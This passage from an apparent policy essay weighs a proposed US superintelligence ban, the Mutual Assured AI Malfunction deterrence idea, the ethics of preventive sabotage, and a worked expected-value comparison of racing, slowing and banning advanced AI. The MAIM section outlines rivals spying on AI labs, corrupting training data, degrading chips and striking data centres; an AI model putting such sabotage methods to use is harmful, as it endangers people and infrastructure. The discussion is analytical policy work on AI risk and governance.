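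The other answer is that a state should stop doing something disastrous whether or not others stop. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill, told the Associated Press that an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely result of the current path. If he is right, it hardly matters which country causes the catastrophe, and stopping the country closest to it gives everyone more time. Stopping American development would also slow Chinese companies, which learn from American models. And it would give China better evidence than any speech could that the United States did not want to dominate it.

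Besides setting an example with a national ban, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. An earlier Sanders bill, from March 2026, would restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. This would give other governments a practical reason to copy the law, though China would have less reason because it is already learning to do without American chips.

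The ban on superintelligence is easier for the United States to justify without China's agreement than the pause is. If no company is about to build superintelligence, the ban would give up little now, and Congress could repeal it if China came close. But waiting to build until a rival does works only if the United States would notice in time and could still catch up. The pause would make catching up harder, because it would immediately stop work on ordinary leading models. Passing it without China's consent would be easier to defend if it had a fixed end date, or if it took effect only when China accepted a matching limit.

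### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can restrain each other without an agreement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to wreck the project.

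They argue that rivals would have a reason to do so whatever happened. If the state lost control of a superintelligence, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy. In either case they would do better to stop the project before it finished. The threat would work in stages:

1. Each state watches the other's AI projects. Its spies recruit insiders and break into phones and office messaging systems to learn what a company is building.
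2. Each state makes it known that it will disable any project it considers a bid for dominance, and what it would do first, second and third.
3. If a project goes ahead anyway, the rival sabotages it in secret. It might corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs badly.
4. If that fails, the rival escalates to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

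Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation largely exists already, because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is hard. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build, and spies could still get in. They want states to preserve the balance by agreeing not to build their largest projects deep underground, much as a 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

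They do not expect the stalemate to last for decades. They want it to make inspection attractive, since a state that lets inspectors in gives its rival less reason to attack. Two of the three authors, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, once encouraged the race, but in this paper they argue that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite an attack.

### Would the threat work?

It's hard to say when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. The same data centre might be used to run a chatbot this month and design a more powerful model the next. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments should agree on the steps of escalation in advance and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also admit that defining thresholds is a hard problem that engineering cannot solve.

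False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose that 5 of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that spies correctly flag 90% of these but wrongly flag 10% of the others. They would flag about 14 projects, of which nine or ten would be harmless. A state that sabotaged every flagged project would mostly attack companies that had done nothing unusual, and their government would probably retaliate.

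A state can't deter an AI project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI ability comes mainly from computing, most of which sits in big data centres. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train models and their scores on standard tests. This is a good reason to expect today's most capable project to be a large one, but in five years better algorithms could let a smaller project do more than the correlation predicts.

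Sabotage might also achieve less than its advocates hope. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant and probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI company could similarly restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Secret damage also deters nobody if the victim blames a software bug, so a state has to make the general threat public even if it keeps each attack secret.

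The most serious worry is that MAIM would encourage states to act too soon. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not apply to AGI. Because the first state to finish might win everything, each has a reason to launch an unsafe system before its rival does. This is close to Tan's account of the suicide region. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that sabotage happens while the system is still in training, so a state that rushes will lose its project before it can launch.

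That answer works only if the rival notices the sprint in time. If AI that improves itself could go from harmless to overwhelming in a few weeks, a state would have to strike before the danger was clear or risk being too late. Knowing this, a project's owners would have a reason to hurry or to hide their work. MAIM is therefore more convincing when progress is slow enough to watch than when it is fast, which is the situation its proponents fear most.

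### Is preventive sabotage ever justified?

Sabotaging a project that might become dangerous in a year is harder to justify as self-defence than stopping an attack that is about to happen. But a state that builds an AI it may be unable to control endangers everyone, and most people think it is right to take the keys from a drunk driver, who also endangers others, before he hits someone. Secretly spoiling a training run could be proportionate if it would kill nobody and prevent a serious risk of extinction.

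Someone who takes a drunk driver's keys has a much weaker case if he is also drunk and plans to drive. Similarly, a state that attacks a rival's AI project while running a similar one can't credibly claim that it only wants to protect humanity. Its case would be stronger if it had accepted the same limit itself, offered inspections, and shared its evidence with governments outside the race. The tests for a just war also require it to try less harmful methods first. An attack on a data centre's power supply could cut power to a hospital on the same grid or shut down hospital records kept on the same computers, and a missile strike on China or the United States could start a nuclear war.

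Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. China then kept a fairly small arsenal for decades, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test. Nobody in Washington could have counted on this outcome in 1964, but an attack would have made it far less likely.

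In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. A government that lost a data centre to a missile could respond the same way by hiding its chips in warehouses, a thousand at a time.

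## A comparison worked through with numbers

Racing, slowing down and agreeing on limits each affect who is likely to build advanced AI first and how safe it will be. A government can combine its estimates of these effects in a short calculation. The inputs are mostly guesses, so the answer is too, but the calculation shows which guesses matter.

As in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, our own safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth *v*, which is 1 minus the enmity. Each side's safety is its chance of avoiding a catastrophe if it finishes first. A policy is then worth:

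(chance we win × our safety) + (chance the rival wins × its safety × *v*)

### An invented example

Suppose that if we race, we have a 90% chance of finishing first, our safety is 0.8 and the rival's is 0.7. If we slow down, our chance of finishing first falls to 70%, but our safety rises to 0.95. The rival feels less pressure, so its safety rises to 0.8. These numbers are invented. If *v* is 0.5, the two policies are worth:

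- Racing: (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.755
- Slowing: (0.7 × 0.95) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.785

So we should slow down. But if *v* is 0.1, racing is worth 0.727 and slowing only 0.689, so we should race. The chances of the three outcomes explain why:

| Outcome | Racing | Slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Our safe win | 72% | 66.5% |
| Rival's safe win | 7% | 24% |
| Catastrophe | 21% | 9.5% |

Slowing makes a rival's safe win 17 percentage points more likely. Of those points, 11.5 would otherwise have been catastrophes and 5.5 would have been our own safe wins. If *v* is the value of a rival's safe win as a fraction of our own, racing and slowing are equally good when 17 × *v* equals 5.5, which makes *v* about 0.32. With these inputs, a government should race only if it thinks a rival's safe win is worth less than about a third of its own.

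This break-even figure is more useful than the scores. Officials who disagree about whether *v* is 0.5 or 0.8 don't need to settle that disagreement, because they should slow down either way.

### Which input matters most

With *v* at 0.5, slowing is ahead by 0.03. The next table changes one input at a time. Its last column shows how much that gap changes when the input changes by 0.1, or by ten percentage points.

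| Input | Value in the example | Racing becomes better if it | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our safety if we race | 0.8 | rises above 0.83 | 0.090 |
| Our safety if we slow | 0.95 | falls below 0.91 | 0.070 |
| Our chance of winning if we slow | 70% | falls below 65% | 0.055 |
| Our chance of winning if we race | 90% | rises above 97% | 0.045 |
| *v* | 0.5 | falls below 0.32 | 0.017 |
| Rival's safety if we slow | 0.8 | falls below 0.6 | 0.015 |
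| Rival's safety if we race | 0.7 | (no value is high enough) | 0.005 |

Our own safety affects the result most. If racing lowered it only to 0.84 instead of 0.8, we should race. An equal change in *v* has only about a fifth of the effect, though people disagree about *v* so widely that it can still change the answer. The rival's safety if we race has little effect, because the rival seldom wins in that case.

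So a government with only a few months to study the question should probably spend them finding out how much safer a slowdown would make its own systems. Its own developers can help it measure this.

### Published estimates of catastrophe

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, which asks AI researchers how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about a tenth of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and those at the leading companies were probably underrepresented.

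The wording affects the answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on the 2023 survey, report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey frames its question about extinction. In another survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers could name their own main concern, and only 3% named existential risk, Portfolio reports. The two surveys' results are compatible, since people can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

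Forecasters have given lower figures. AI specialists in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance of AI wiping out humanity this century at about 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, put it at about 0.4%. Both figures leave out disempowerment, which the AI Impacts question includes.

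Individual estimates range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Such lists need care because they can disagree about the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts him at 50%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

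*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10% to the AI Impacts question. This is weak support for the researchers' figure, because the models were trained on human writing, which includes a great deal about this risk.

Some published figures are based on a definition of "catastrophe" that is much too broad for this calculation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. IDM explains that losses of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. The stock market can lose that much in a bad day, and such a loss shouldn't be scored the same as extinction.

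Even the AI Impacts figure can't be used directly in the formula, which needs one estimate for racing and another for slowing down. In the 2024 survey, about half the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, but the researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

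### A racer, a pacer and a supporter of a ban

The next table uses inputs that three people with different views might choose. Each person starts from a published estimate of the total danger, but the split of that danger between policies is invented, as are all the other inputs.

The committed racer accepts the tournament's 3%. The supporter of pacing uses Amodei's estimate that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation is between 10% and 25%, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes. The supporter of a ban agrees with Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. (Others favour a ban at lower odds. *An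 International Agreement* cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20%.)

A ban adds a fourth outcome, in which nobody builds advanced AI. In the table, this outcome has a value of 0.7, and the ban has a 70% chance of holding. If the ban fails, the rival wins.

| | Racer | Supporter of pacing | Supporter of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our chance of winning if we race | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Our chance of winning if we slow | 60% | 85% | 80% |
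| Our safety if we race | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Our safety if we slow | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Rival's safety, whatever we do | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| *v* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Value of racing** | **0.88** | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| **Value of slowing** | 0.63 | **0.79** | 0.53 |
| **Value of a ban** | 0.52 | 0.53 | **0.57** |

All three get the answer they wanted, but not because of *v*. If the racer raised *v* to 0.5, racing would still score higher than slowing, 0.92 to 0.78. If the supporter of pacing lowered it to 0.1, slowing would still score highest, and if the supporter of a ban did the same, so would the ban. All three could therefore change their views of the Chinese Communist Party this much without changing their minds about what to do.

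They disagree mainly about facts. The racer thinks slowing down would make our AI barely safer and lower our chance of winning by 30 percentage points. The supporter of pacing thinks it would make our AI much safer and lower that chance by only five points. With the racer's numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 3.2% under either policy, because slowing down makes the less careful rival more likely to win. Evidence could narrow these disagreements, for instance by showing how many dangerous faults testers find only with an extra three months.

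*v* depends partly on what China would do with a lead, which is a question of fact, and partly on how bad it would be to live under Chinese dominance compared with everyone dying, which is a question of value. Two people who agreed on every forecast could still disagree on the second question. Bauschard's doubts about the danger of a Chinese lead mostly concern the first.

The value of a world without advanced AI matters more here. If the ban's supporter lowered this value from 0.7 to 0.6, slowing would beat the ban by 0.53 to 0.50. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure would probably set the value even lower. Someone who expects the ban to end once researchers know how to build AI safely would set it close to 1, because the benefits would only be delayed. At a value of 1, even the supporter of pacing should prefer a ban that had more than a 75% chance of holding.

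### What the calculation leaves out

The formula gives the same score to a risk people accepted and a risk a foreign government imposed on them. It also counts outcomes from one state's point of view. Tan points out that when two states would suffer equally in a catastrophe, the total loss is twice each state's loss, so a state that counts only its own loss will deploy AI too early even if it estimates that loss correctly.

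The formula also doesn't distinguish between ways of winning. If our agents murdered a hundred of the rival's engineers, our chance of finishing first while going slowly might rise from 70% to 80%. In the first example, with *v* at 0.5, the value of slowing would then rise from 0.785 to 0.84. Most people think a government must not do this, whatever it would gain. Such a duty limits which policies a government may compare, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a small deduction from the score.

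The single score of 0 for catastrophe covers different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the collapse of civilisation from extinction, which would also require some way of killing all the survivors. If people recovered from some catastrophes, the average score for a catastrophe would be above 0. In the first example, with *v* still at 0.5, an average above about 0.26 would make racing better. So people who get a high probability of catastrophe by defining it broadly should also give it a higher score.

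Defeat and extinction also look more different over a long period. Germany and Japan lost a war completely in 1945 and were rich democracies a generation later. Someone who cares about the next thousand years may therefore put *v* close to 1, unless they think AI would let the winner stay in power permanently. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction would make *v* negative, and the formula would still work.

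Each policy also changes what the rival does, and the first example includes only a little of this. Suppose our racing makes the rival race harder, so that our chance of winning is only 80%, our safety falls to 0.75 and the rival's falls to 0.6. At a *v* of 0.1, racing is then worth 0.61 and slowing 0.69, so slowing becomes the better policy even for someone who dreads a rival's victory. The rival's response could also favour racing. If the rival sped up whenever we slowed down, cutting our chance of winning to 50%, slowing would be worth only 0.675 at a *v* of 0.5, against 0.755 for racing.

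Finally, a government may be unsure which moral view is right. If it is only unsure about *v*, it can use an average. Equal confidence in 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.5, which favours slowing in the first example. This doesn't work for a view that forbids imposing a risk of extinction on people without their consent, because that view gives no number to average. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose weighing moral views by their probability where the views share a scale, and treating them somewhat like voters where they don't. A government could at least notice when several serious moral views prohibit a policy that scores only slightly higher than the alternative.

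### Avoiding the worst outcome

Some people would rather not multiply such uncertain numbers. They can instead use the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Applied strictly, the rule can't decide between racing, slowing and an imperfect ban, because all three can end in catastrophe and so tie at 0.

A more useful version chooses the policy with the smallest chance of the worst outcome. In the first example that is slowing, with a 9.5% chance of catastrophe against 21%, whatever *v* is between 0 and 1. The three people in the later table would get these chances:

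| Chance of catastrophe | Racer | Supporter of pacing | Supporter of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 3.2% | 21% | 50% |
| Slowing | 3.2% | 13% | 42% |
| Ban | 1.5% | 9% | 15% |

The rule favours the ban for everyone, including the racer. He would have to give up an 87% chance of a safe win, and accept a nearly 30% chance of a safe rival victory he considers dreadful, to reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than two percentage points. Few people are that cautious about anything else. The result also depends on which outcome someone considers worst, so the same rule can favour racing for a person who thinks a rival's permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction.

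John Rawls, who made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it sensible only in the unusual case where the probabilities are very unreliable, the other choices risk something intolerable, and the person choosing cares little about gains beyond what the safest choice guarantees. The first two conditions fit advanced AI fairly well, but the third doesn't hold for anyone who expects AI to cure most diseases. Tan cites economists who reach a milder conclusion, that deep uncertainty about catastrophes justifies strong precautions because ordinary averages become unreliable. That is a good reason to favor slowing when the scores are close, as they are in the first example.

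### Signs of a rigged calculation

Anyone can get the verdict they want by choosing the inputs, most easily by setting one of them to 0 or 1. If the rival is certain to win whenever we slow down, then slowing down to make our own AI safer gains us nothing, since we never get to use it. If the rival's safety is 0, its victory is always a catastrophe and *v* no longer affects the result. If catastrophe has a value of minus infinity, every policy with any chance of catastrophe also scores minus infinity, so the calculation can't rank those policies.

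Other tricks are harder to see. An advocate of racing may assume that it raises our chance of winning without reducing our safety, which leaves out the main danger of racing. An advocate of slowing may count the gain in safety but forget that slowing could lower our chance of winning. Either advocate may give our own developers a safety of 0.95 and the rival's 0.3, though both groups of developers use similar methods and hire from the same universities. Or they may compare their favourite policy only with a foolish one, such as stopping for ever while the rival carries on.

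Officials who do this calculation honestly report a range for each input and the value at which the verdict would change. A government can make cheating harder by having officials write down their inputs before anyone works out the scores, and by asking officials who oppose the policy to do the same. It should be suspicious if someone lowers their estimate of our safety from 0.95 to 0.8 after a new safety test and, the same day, raises their estimate of the danger from the rival, because they may have made the second change to preserve the verdict.
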